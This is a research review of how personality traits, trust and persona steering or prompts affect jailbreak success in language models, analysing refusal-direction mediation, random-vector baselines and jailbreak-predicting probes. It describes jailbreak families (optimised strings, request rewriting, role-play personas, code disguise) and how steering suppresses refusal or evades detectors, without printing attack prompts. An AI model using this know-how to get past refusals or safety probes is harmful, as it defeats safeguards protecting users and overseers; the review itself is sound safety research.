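Steering toward either pole of every trait raised the ASR above the neutral 4%, even though the two poles push activations in exactly opposite directions. If only movement along the refusal direction mattered, one pole should have raised the ASR and the other should have left it near 4%. Part of the increase therefore seems to come from disturbing the activations in any direction. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much, but the paper reports no such test.

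Subtracting one pole's figure from the other's cancels whatever damage they share. The resulting differences follow nearly the same order as the cosines, which supports the alignment account better than the raw figures do. Extraversion is an exception, because its slightly negative cosine implies that the high pole should be more dangerous. With only five traits, the pattern is suggestive at best.

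The account also does not carry over to other models. In Qwen3.5-9B, the cosines had the same signs as in Llama, but steering towards high conscientiousness gave an ASR of only 3.5%, and high agreeableness gave 8.0%. Steering towards both gave 23.5%, and a conscientious, extraverted but disagreeable persona gave 44.5%, the highest in that model. Adding the traits' separate effects would not predict these results.

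The angles between the trait vectors were similar in all four models, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.99, but the average attack success rate with steering ranged from 3.5% to 61.8%. Two models can therefore arrange personality traits in nearly the same way and still differ widely in how often attacks succeed under steering.

Some of that difference may arise because the researchers used the same steering strength, α = 1, in all four models, although activations can be far larger in one model than in another. If Gemma-3-27B's activations are as large as those Sadeghi and Becker measured in Gemma-3-12B, adding a steering vector of length 1 would hardly affect the model. Every steered persona in Gemma-3-27B had an ASR between 9.5 and 11.7%, compared with 10.7% for the neutral persona without steering, which fits this explanation. Li and colleagues attribute the similar rates to robust safeguards,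 but they matched the strength of steering and prompting only in Llama.

The paper's summary of statistical tests lists a rank correlation of 0.70 between models under steering, which would mean that persona rankings carry over from one steered model to another. But the attack success rates for individual personas in Llama and Gemma give a correlation of only about 0.24, which fits the paper's main conclusion that the rankings do not carry over.

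The reversal reappeared in one other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. With steering at α = 1, the conscientious, agreeable persona had an ASR of 51%, compared with 34% for the careless one. With system prompts, the rates were 6% and 22%, respectively. A second reasoning model, QwQ-32B, showed no clear reversal.

### Training the same traits into a model

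Training is a third way to give a model these traits. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 66 statements from personality questionnaires, covering conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability (low neuroticism). The model learned to disagree with negative statements such as "I insult people", even while an algorithm pushed its activations towards agreeing. The ASR then fell to nearly zero for plain harmful requests and for five kinds of jailbreak, although the training contained no harmful requests.

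Greater caution in general explains only a little of this. The trained model refused 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 53% before training. But personality may not be the cause, because Merzouk and colleagues rewarded the model for rejecting unpleasant statements under pressure, which is close to practising refusal. The contrasting steering result also comes from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B.

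### Personality prompts combined with jailbreaks

Park and colleagues tested whether traits have fixed effects when someone is also trying to jailbreak the model. They gave seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters a prose description of the high end of each trait, and combined these descriptions with three attacks. The first uses a second model to rewrite the request, the second optimises a string of text using the target's output probabilities, and the third evolves human-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. They prepared each attack against the model in its default state and reused it unchanged with each of the five trait descriptions.

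In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the ASR above its default level, but the same trait often had different effects in different combinations. In Llama-2-7B, the conscientious personality raised the ASR from 2 to 58% under the optimised-string attack, lowered it by 2 points under the rewriting attack, and did not change it under the genetic attack. Over all 21 combinations, conscientiousness raised the ASR in eight and lowered it in eight.

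The jump was similarly large on a set of 520 requests from the same collection as the main experiment's 50, with ASR rising from 1.5 to 54%. On two other collections, however, Llama-2-7B's ASR was 0% in every state. The researchers scored those collections with a cruder method that looks for stock refusal phrases, but this cannot explain the zeros, since ASR still rose from 2 to 56% on the original 50 requests under the same method. The models normally picked the most probable next token every time. When the researchers allowed more random choices, the default ASR rose to 20% and the gaps between personalities narrowed.

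Models with similar default attack success rates (ASRs) can respond differently to personality prompts. Under the optimised-string attack, the default ASR was 88% for Llama-3-8B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Extraversion lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR to 38%, but no personality brought Llama-3-8B's below 72%.

Trait effects are more consistent when the model and attack stay the same. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each personality description, kept ten versions of each, and tested them on Llama-2-13B with the optimised-string attack.

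| Trait (high pole) | ASR, original description | Average ASR, ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38% | 46.8% |
| Neuroticism | 22% | 36.8% |
| Extraversion | 18% | 34.8% |
| Conscientiousness | 14% | 20.0% |
| Agreeableness | 6% | 18.4% |

The order stayed the same, and the trait accounted for 73.5% of the variance in ASR among the 50 paraphrases (η² = 0.735):

$$\eta^2=\frac{\text{variation between traits}}{\text{total variation}}$$

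Whether a trait raised or lowered the attack success rate (ASR) was less stable than the order of the traits. The ASR was 14% with no personality. Compared with that baseline, the original description of agreeableness appeared to make the model harder to jailbreak, while its paraphrases made it slightly easier on average. For four of the five traits, the original description had a lower ASR than all ten of its paraphrases.

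The paraphrases also had to keep the original's sentence order and approximate length, so the 73.5% may partly reflect the structure of five particular texts. Using several independently written descriptions of each trait would separate the effect of the trait from the effect of text structure.

The order of the traits also stays fairly stable when the requests change. In Llama-3.1-8B under the optimised-string attack, the five traits ranked identically on all three collections of requests, with conscientiousness the riskiest and extraversion the safest. In Llama-2-13B, openness was the riskiest and agreeableness the safest every time.

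A ranking of role prompts by attack success rate on one model may not hold at all on another. Park and colleagues tested 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as a data analyst and a philosophy tutor, on two sizes of Llama 2 with the optimised-string attack. With the data analyst prompt, the attack succeeded 74% of the time on the 7B model and 12% on the 13B model. With the philosophy tutor prompt, it succeeded 24% and 64% of the time. Across all 15 prompts, the rank correlation between the two models is about −0.04.

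### An axis learned from jailbreak outcomes

Park and colleagues call the weight vector of their Llama-2-13B probe a refusal-related axis, but they do not report how closely it matches Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. The weight vector is also not a direction for any trait, because Park and colleagues trained the probe on jailbreak outcomes.

The way a logistic probe learns also makes a high correlation between the states' projections and their ASRs likely, such as the 0.94 they found. Training pushes this sum over all examples towards zero:

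$$\sum_i (y_i-p_i)\,x_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if jailbreak *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, $p_i$ is the probe's predicted probability of success, and $x_i$ is the activation. Some combination of the activation's numbers very likely reveals which personality prompt the model has read, because each activation has 5,120 numbers and there were only 300 examples. If so, the probe's errors tend to cancel within each state as well as overall, and its average prediction for a state comes close to that state's attack success rate. A probe could match these averages by distinguishing the six prompts, without learning anything general about jailbreaks.

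The correlation of 0.61 on the 15 shared role prompts is a better guide to the axis's value because the probe was not trained on those prompts. However, both correlations have wide confidence intervals.

Li and colleagues had directions for all five traits but used them to steer models and compare angles, not to predict harmful answers. They could have measured how far prompted models' activations lay along each direction and checked whether that predicted which requests the models would answer.

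### How the two studies fit together

One study finds that the riskiest personas are largely the same in every model, while the other finds that no trait has a fixed effect. The studies use different personas, test different poles of the traits, and differ in whether they add an attack. Both tested the high pole of each trait in Llama-3.1-8B, so those results can be compared directly.

| High pole | Plain request (Li) | Rewriting attack (Park) | Optimised string (Park) | Genetic attack (Park) |
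|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trait | 3.3% | 4% | 90% | 54% |
| Openness | 10.5% | 8% | 82% | 58% |
| Conscientiousness | 5.4% | 8% | 86% | 42% |
| Extraversion | 5.6% | 6% | 38% | 36% |
| Agreeableness | 2.7% | 2% | 52% | 2% |
| Neuroticism | 31.3% | 12% | 72% | 48% |

Part of the disagreement about whether a trait raises or lowers risk comes from the model's baseline compliance rate. Most traits appear harmful in a model that answers only 3% of plain harmful requests, because it has little room to become safer, while all five appear protective in a model that already complies with 90% of attacks and can hardly get worse.

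The order of the traits is therefore more informative than the sign of their effects. Under the rewriting attack, the order is close to that for plain requests, with neuroticism the riskiest and agreeableness the safest, although each 2 points there is a single request. The optimised string produces a different order. The order may be similar under the rewriting attack because a rewritten request is still ordinary language. An optimised string works by other means, and a personality prompt might interfere with it for reasons unrelated to the trait's meaning.

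The added attack is a likelier reason for the unstable rankings than the difference in poles. Li and colleagues included personas that describe carelessness or cruelty, which might lead any model to misbehave. If those personas produced all the agreement between models, it should disappear when only the five high poles are compared. The rank correlations between their models are still about 0.5 to 0.9 in that case, although five traits are too few to settle the matter.

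Some differences between traits are fairly consistent even under attack. In the 21 combinations that Park and colleagues tested, the agreeable personality had a lower attack success rate than the open one in 14 and a higher rate in only 3. Li and colleagues found agreeableness safer than openness in all four of their models when they used system prompts. These results count against Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that agreeable models are easier to jailbreak because they are accommodating, at least when the trait comes from a prompt.

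The studies' results still differ for plain requests. The neurotic personality led Llama-3.1-8B to answer 31% of them in one study, but no personality led any model to answer any in the other. The studies also used different prompts, requests and standards for success. Li and colleagues counted any reply that the classifier marked unsafe, while Park and colleagues counted only replies that GPT-4 scored 10, the maximum, for harmfulness and completeness.

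## Whether the effect runs through the refusal direction

Steering a model to trust its user, or to adopt an obliging or conscientious character, can make it answer requests it would normally refuse. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect runs through the refusal direction. If a trust or persona score only duplicates the refusal signal, it adds nothing to a refusal score when predicting jailbreaks. The evidence suggests that the effect often runs through the refusal signal, but experiments have not yet held that signal fixed while changing trust or persona.

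### Three explanations and their predictions

An apparent trust or persona effect might actually come from the refusal signal. For example, a probe meant to detect trust might only learn to predict refusals.

Refusal might instead be a mediator, a step through which a cause has its effect. In that case, the model would actually estimate what its user is like or adopt a character, and later layers would use that to raise or lower the refusal signal.

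Trust or persona might also change the model's answer without changing the refusal signal. For example, they could make the request seem harmless while the refusal signal stays the same. If seeming harmless weakens the signal, the signal is still a mediator, and the judgement of harm is an earlier step in the same chain.

| Explanation | Trust score when there is nothing to refuse | Steering trust while holding refusal at its normal level | What a trust score adds to a refusal score |
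|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled refusal | Follows the model's readiness to refuse | No effect on harmful answers | Nothing |
| Refusal as mediator | Follows the user's apparent character | No effect on harmful answers | Nothing, if refusal is measured just before the reply |
| Separate route | Follows the user's apparent character | Still produces harmful answers | Extra information |

The effect may run partly through the refusal direction and partly through other routes. Even if it runs entirely through the refusal direction, representations of trust or persona could still be useful for predicting jailbreaks, because they may be measurable before the harmful request arrives, when there is not yet anything to refuse.

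Some evidence already counts against the possibility that the steered direction is just a mislabelled refusal direction. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B's evil persona while asking it questions about itself, which gave it nothing to refuse. Its answers were rated more evil, rising from 3.1 to 4.9 on a scale that starts at 1, so the steering changed more than refusal. With the same steering, the evil persona complied with 95% of harmful requests, up from 0%, and the default persona complied with 45%. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the harmful compliance follows from the shift in persona, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the default persona complied with many requests without sounding any more evil.

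The Assistant Axis also seems distinct from the refusal direction. Zhong and Li built a version of the axis for two models, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas two identical directions would have a similarity of 1.

### How later layers can restore an overlap

A low cosine similarity rules out mislabelling more easily than it rules out mediation. Suppose that activations have two numbers, that refusal is the direction (1, 0), and that trust is the direction (−0.6, 0.8). A harmful request produces the activation (5, 1), so its projection onto refusal is 5. Steering by three units of trust gives

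$$(5,1)+3\,(-0.6,\,0.8)=(3.2,\,3.4)$$

and the refusal projection falls by 1.8. This happens because the two directions overlap, with a cosine of −0.6.

Orthogonalisation removes the overlap by subtracting the part of the trust vector that lies along refusal:

$$t_\perp=t-(t\cdot r)\,r=(-0.6,\,0.8)+0.6\,(1,0)=(0,\,0.8)$$

Steering by three units of the new vector gives (5, 3.4). The refusal projection is still 5, so at this layer the steering has no effect on refusal.

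But the model has more layers. Suppose the next one lowers refusal when trust is high, by subtracting half of the second number from the first. The refusal projections after that layer are then:

| Steering | Before the next layer | After the next layer | Drop caused by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4.5 | – |
| Trust vector | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Trust vector without the overlap | 5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

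Removing the overlap eliminated only 60% of the drop, because the next layer recreated the rest. A vector at right angles to the refusal direction in one layer can therefore still act entirely through refusal. This may be why removing the refusal component from the trust vectors in Llama-3.2-3B made little difference. A right angle would show that trust has no effect on the refusal signal only at the layer where the model finally uses that signal.

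### A test that holds refusal fixed

A mediation test would steer trust and stop the refusal signal from responding. Let *H*(*t*, *R*) be the rate of harmful answers, where *t* is 1 with trust steering and 0 without it. *R*₀ stands for the refusal projections in the normal run and *R*₁ for those in the steered run. Then

$$\text{total effect}=H(1,R_1)-H(0,R_0)$$
$$\text{direct effect}=H(1,R_0)-H(0,R_0)$$
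$$\text{indirect effect}=H(0,R_1)-H(0,R_0)$$

Researchers would measure the direct effect by steering trust and, at every later layer, resetting the refusal projection to its value in the unsteered run. They would measure the indirect effect by leaving trust alone and setting the refusal projection to its values from the steered run.

Suppose steering a model's trust representation raises its rate of harmful answers from 10% to 50%. If resetting activations along the refusal direction to their unsteered values during steering lowers the rate to 20%, the direct effect of steering is 10 percentage points. If copying only the steered refusal values into an unsteered run gives a rate of 40%, the indirect effect through refusal is 30 points. Most of the 40-point total effect would then run through refusal. In real models, the two effects may not add up to the total, because trust and refusal can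 interact.

The test should set the refusal projection to its normal value rather than zero, because deleting a direction can have unexpected effects. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, deleted the refusal direction from the output of one layer of OLMo-3-7B. This reversed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, 33 from answering to refusing and 17 from refusing to answering. Deleting five random directions reversed none.

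The test must also cover all the directions involved in refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, Reblitz-Richardson could remove only 4% of refusals with the best single direction while keeping the output coherent. If the test reset only that direction, trust could still affect most of the refusal mechanism, and the test would overestimate the direct effect.

Mislabelling and mediation both predict no direct effect, so telling them apart requires a second check. Researchers could compare trust scores for honest and deceptive users who ask the same harmless question. A difference would suggest that the score tracks something about the users and not just the model's readiness to refuse.

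### The nearest experiment so far

Zhong and Li's study comes closest to this design. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a compliant persona, then tried various ways to restore refusal. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests that each model refused.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97% | 69% |
| Persona steering | 2% | 32% |
| Refusal direction added at an earlier layer | 3% | 23% |
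| Refusal direction added at two later layers | 66% | 70% |
| Persona direction removed at the steered layer | 97% | 67% |
| Persona direction removed two layers later | 86% | 76% |
| Persona direction removed four layers later | 50% | 38% |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 2% | 32% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal but the persona stops it from being expressed in late layers. Their most striking result, the recovery of Llama's refusal rate from 2 to 97%, is weak evidence for this. They added the persona vector and removed everything along its direction at the same layer, which mostly undid their own intervention. Removing the direction at later layers is a more informative test. It still restored most of Llama's refusals two layers later, but only about half four layers later, possibly because other directions were carrying part of the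 effect by then.

The failure of the early refusal vector is also hard to interpret. Llama refused 86% of requests when the persona direction was removed two layers after steering, but only 32% when the early refusal vector was also added. The early vector therefore seems to disrupt refusal by itself, a problem Zhong and Li acknowledge. Adding refusal late helped, but a strong push along the refusal direction can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so this result does not show what would have happened if refusal had stayed at its normal level.

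The persona is close to refusal by design, because the researchers built it by contrasting instructions to give full, direct answers with instructions to withhold information, deflect and refuse. So although the vector has low cosine similarity with the refusal direction, the experiment provides little evidence about personas defined without reference to refusing, such as a pirate or a therapist.

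The drop in Llama's refusals also overstates the harm, because only 42% of the steered replies were harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic.

### Overlap with refusal in steering vectors

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* provides the strongest evidence that refusal is involved. The researchers built vectors for nine behaviours, including flattery, openness, making things up and a wish to survive, and used them to steer Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple attacks. One attack forbids the usual refusal wording, and the other dictates how the reply should begin.

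Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points for some behaviours and lowered it by up to 50 for others. Without an attack, the changes were usually below 15 points. Vectors for flattery and openness tended to raise the rate, while a vector for coordinating with other AIs lowered it, so the everyday meaning of a behaviour did not reliably predict its effect.

Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating each vector's cosine to the change in ASR per unit of steering. The cosine explained 85 to 91% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models with the attack that dictates an opening. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2% with that attack but 88% with the other. Each line was fitted to only nine vectors, but the pattern recurs across models and attacks.

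The fitted line for Qwen2.5-32B has a slope of −193, so a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction would raise the ASR by about 19 percentage points more per unit of steering than a vector at right angles to it. For Llama-2-7B, the slope is −37 and the difference is about 4 points. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to overlap with refusal. But cosine similarity ignores length, and they did not scale their steering vectors to a common length, so the larger models may simply have been steered more strongly.

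Researchers then removed the refusal component from each vector and steered again. The changes in attack success rate (ASR) would have vanished if that component caused the whole effect, but they shrank by 11% on average in Qwen2.5-3B and by 15 to 25% in the other models. The refusal component therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the effect when removed, even though it explains nearly all the differences between vectors.

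The two results are compatible if overlap at the steered layer is correlated with other changes that affect refusal in later layers. In the worked example, removing the overlap would cut the drop by 20% if the next layer subtracted three times the second number instead of half of it. If every steering vector also had the same ratio between its two components, the overlap would perfectly predict the size of each vector's effect but cause only a fifth of it. The paper suggests that later layers may regenerate what was removed, or that refusal may occupy several directions, of which the researchers removed only one.

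Two further findings suggest that these vectors act on refusal. Reversing the steering roughly reversed its effect on the ASR, which general damage to the model would not do. Qwen models also refused fewer harmless requests when steered with a vector pointing away from refusal, and many more when steered with one pointing towards it.

*Steering Externalities* instead attributes the weakening of safeguards under ordinary steering to a shift in the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, which makes the first few words of a refusal less likely. The researchers used only harmless data to build one vector for complying with requests and another for writing in JSON. The compliance vector cut Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from Llama-2-7B-Chat from 61% to 74%. Both vectors also made harmful answers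 more common.

This account resembles the idea that steering makes a request seem harmless, but the shift in activations does not establish that idea. Models normally refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones, so activations for the two groups differ in both judged harm and readiness to refuse. A shift from one group towards the other could reflect a change in either. The compliance vector is also clearly mislabelled, because the researchers computed a direction separating refusals from compliant replies and reversed its sign. The JSON vector is better evidence of an indirect effect, because its construction did not involve refusal.

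### Random directions as a baseline

Adding random vectors to a model's activations can also weaken its safeguards. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama, Qwen and Falcon models. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to between 1 and 13%, depending on the model and the request. The first version of the paper gave a range of 2 to 27%. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors and 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

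They also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them with harmless meanings such as brand identity or the Portuguese language. On average, these features jailbroke the model about as often as random vectors did, but some were much more dangerous than others. One feature succeeded on 35 of the 100 requests, while 18% of features failed on all of them. If every feature had had the same independent chance of success on each request, at most about 1% would have failed on all 100.

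Korznikov and colleagues tested whether overlap with the refusal direction explained which features were dangerous. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with that direction, and the most harmful one had 0.005. They reject simple alignment with the refusal direction as the main mechanism and propose that steering interferes with the nonlinear processing that produces refusals.

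This result shows that a vector can weaken safeguards without directly opposing the refusal direction, though refusal may still play a part. Later layers could turn a change perpendicular to the refusal direction into a weaker refusal signal. Consistent with this, random steering had much less effect in late layers, where less processing remains. Averaging several random vectors that worked on one request produced a vector that worked on other requests about four times as often as single random vectors did. This suggests that the successful vectors shared a component, which might act on refusal.

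The comparison of cosines is also narrow, because Korznikov and colleagues looked only at the most harmful features, all of which had cosines close to zero. Selecting features this way could hide a link between overlap and harmfulness. To test whether overlap matters, they would need features with a wide range of cosines, including some that made the model safer. But their models started at 0% harmful answers, so no vector could have lowered the rate.

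The disagreement with the study of nine behaviours is therefore smaller than it looks. Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which of those behaviours raise or lower the ASR, probably because their vectors vary widely in how much they overlap with it. Overlap cannot explain why random vectors are dangerous, since they hardly overlap with refusal at all. Even for the nine behaviours, most of the effect remained after the researchers removed the overlap. Both studies are consistent with refusal as a mediator, but they also suggest that a single cosine is a poor measure of its role.

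Claims about trust and persona also need random vectors as a baseline. If a persona vector raises harmful answers by 5 percentage points, a random vector of the same length might do the same. Because random vectors differ in their effects, researchers should test many of them and count how often one has as large an effect as the persona vector. Zhong and Li removed one random direction as a control but did not steer with random vectors, so it is unclear how much of the fall in refusals came from the persona and how much from disturbing the model's activations.

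Projections also need a baseline. Activations vary more along some directions than others, so uniformly random directions can be too weak a baseline. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson found that two uniformly random directions would typically have a cosine of 0.012. When the random directions followed the natural variation of the activations, 5% of them had cosines above 0.07. In GPT-OSS-20B, arguments that a request was acceptable moved the refusal projection towards compliance, but about one in five random directions matched to the activations' variation showed an equally large movement, so the change was not specific to refusal.

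### Judging harm and refusing

If trust makes a request seem harmless, the model's judgement of harm should change, and researchers can look for that change separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured activations at two points. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests produced similar activations whether or not the model refused them. At the last formatting token before the reply, activations clustered by whether the model would refuse. Directions computed at the two points had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

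To test whether the harm and refusal directions have different effects, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. When they steered a harmless request along the harm direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction left it at "No".

The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgement, because pushing the model towards refusal should not produce an agreeable word. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about refusal, because answering "No" is different from declining to answer, as a reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary pointed out. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly promote words that express refusal. If so, it could produce "No" regardless of the model's judgement of the request.

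Later work has only partly reproduced the harm result. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed none in a stricter test with a matched steering strength and a random direction for comparison.

A harm score can also reflect superficial features of the prompt. Chang and colleagues computed harm directions at the last token of the request in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the projections depended largely on which token came last. Harmful and harmless prompts from different collections may end differently, for instance with or without a full stop, so the score is not very informative unless the endings match.

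With those cautions, the two signals help distinguish the possible routes. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Attack family | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play that gives the model a new persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewriting by a second model | Suppressed | Present |
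| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The role-play result supports refusal as a mediator of persona effects. The model still represents the request as harmful, but the persona weakens the refusal that would normally follow. This may also help explain Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that role-play weakened the contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They measured activations just before the reply, where activations mainly reflect the decision to refuse or comply, so the weaker contrast does not necessarily mean that the model represented the requests as less harmful.

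Attacks that rewrite the request seem to work by a different route. The rewritten prompts still activated the refusal direction, but the model answered them, apparently because the requests no longer looked harmful to it. Steering the model towards an unselfish user persona might work in a similar way, since it led Llama 2 13B to describe harmful requests charitably. Measuring the harm signal at the end of the request with and without that steering would test this directly.

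Chua and colleagues measured averages for successful attacks, so their results do not show how well the harm or refusal signal separates successful attacks from failed ones. The choice of layer also matters, because in Llama the harm and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 of 32 and become nearly orthogonal only in late layers. A study that measured both in the middle layers might conclude that persona weakens the judgement of harm when it actually weakens refusal.

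Training the models to activate both directions together on harmful requests cut average attack success rates to between a fifth and a quarter of their original levels. One would expect this if attacks work by separating recognition of harm from refusal. But the training also included written refusals of harmful requests, which could account for some of the improvement.

Refusal may depend more on judged harm in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that the model judged differently on moral grounds, and copied parts of the activations from one request to the other. In OLMo-3-7B, copying only the harm direction reproduced about 33% of the change in the refusal signal. Copying 16 directions that carry moral content reproduced 66% of the change in moral judgement but only 24% of the change in refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content reproduced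 85% of the change in refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction alone. Information about whether a user is honest or cruel might therefore affect refusal more in Llama than in OLMo, though the study did not test information about users.

### Persona effects after refusal is ablated

Another approach is to disable refusal and check whether persona still affects how often the model responds to the same requests. If persona acts only through refusal, the response rate should be equal under every persona. Some difference should remain if persona affects responses in another way.

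Reblitz-Richardson measured how often three models complied with borderline requests under four persona instructions, before and after ablating the refusal direction.

| Model | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 75% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 95% |

In OLMo, the differences between personas shrank towards zero, as mediation predicts. But once a model complies with every request, no difference can remain, whatever its cause. For example, if one persona made OLMo interpret requests more charitably, independently of refusal, that effect would also disappear from the figures when compliance reached 100%.

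The experiment needs compliance near 50%, where it can still rise or fall. Llama seems suitable, because ablation lowered its refusal rate on plainly harmful requests only from 90% to 47.5%. But the same ablation cut Llama's accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%, while random ablations left it at about 75%. A change in persona effects could therefore come from damaged moral judgement instead of weaker refusal. Ablation did not clearly damage moral judgement in Qwen or OLMo, so a fairer test would partially ablate either model and use harmful requests that it still refuses about half the time.

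## How well other signals already predict jailbreak success

A trust or persona score helps to predict jailbreaks only if it adds information that existing predictors lack. To predict which attacks will succeed on a given model, researchers can train a probe on past jailbreak attempts. These probes work fairly well on familiar attacks but poorly on new ones. To compare models, researchers can already get a rough estimate of each model's attack success rate (ASR) from its replies to a few test prompts.

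### Probes trained on jailbreak outcomes

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, giving 10,800 attempts, which presumably include the requests with no attack applied. They tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The median attack succeeded 2% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B and 26% on Ministral-8B.

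For each attempt, they averaged the activations at the prompt's last token over all layers. They then trained probes on these averages to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can also detect nonlinear patterns. Half of the examples were successes, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. On new attempts with the same attacks, accuracy was above 80% in Ministral and both Llama models, and at least 70% in Qwen and Gemma.

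The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy typically fell below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The neural networks had the same problem as the linear probes. Accuracy stayed consistently higher only in Ministral, which had no explicit safety training.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, though they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes could not detect. The drop could also arise because the probes had learned to recognise which attack was used. Suppose attack A succeeds 90% of the time and attack B 10%. A probe that only distinguishes A from B can predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time, but it cannot predict which of A's attempts will fail or whether a new attack, C, will succeed.

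Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold for predicting success. If the threshold is 0 and a new attack produces scores of 3 for successes and 1 for failures, the probe labels every attempt a success. Its accuracy on a balanced sample is then 50%, even though its scores rank the attempts perfectly. The AUROC within each new attack would show whether the probe had lost the signal or only needed a new threshold. The samples are also small, since even the best attack on Llama-3.2-3B succeeded in only 14% of attempts, or about 42 of 300.

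In practice, a threshold that works on one set of prompts can fail on another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that blocks prompts scoring above a threshold for harmfulness. It blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. A threshold chosen to block 1% of ordinary instructions also blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the benchmark.

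How well a detector generalizes depends on what is new about the test. The activation-based detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) performed well on harmful goals that were absent from its calibration data. That is an easier test than an unseen attack family, because the calibration data may have included prompts that disguise their goals in the same way. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the best probes for cyberattack requests performed about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute, but adversarial attacks got past every method more than 1% of the time.

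Trust and persona scores could help because probes trained on jailbreak outcomes transfer poorly to unfamiliar attacks. These probes, like the axis that Park and colleagues learned in Llama-2-13B, need examples of successful and failed attacks. Researchers can build a trust vector without any jailbreaks, so it cannot depend on the quirks of the attacks in a training set. To be useful, it would have to predict the success of unfamiliar attacks better than these probes do, even if it did worse on familiar ones.

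### One vector that stops many attacks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, find much more in common between attacks. They combined 26 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests. For each effective type *a*, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in the activation at the end of the instruction when they added the jailbreak:

$$v_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[x(\text{request}_i\text{ with jailbreak }a)-x(\text{request}_i)\big]$$

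In four chat models, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.49 to 0.66. Vectors from unreadable optimised strings were similar too. The researchers then subtracted each vector while the model answered jailbreaks that had previously worked. The table shows the share of these jailbreaks that still succeeded, averaged over the jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors without the harm direction | Random vector |
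|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped nearly all the others. Three Llama models gave similar results, though with at most 50 jailbreaks each. Removing the vectors' component along a harm direction made them much less effective in every model in the table except MPT. This suggests that many jailbreaks work partly by making a request seem less harmful.

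The harm direction also triggers refusals when added to harmless requests, so it may overlap heavily with the refusal direction. If so, subtracting a jailbreak vector could stop an attack just by pushing the model towards refusal, regardless of how the attack worked. The steering also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by up to 16 percentage points.

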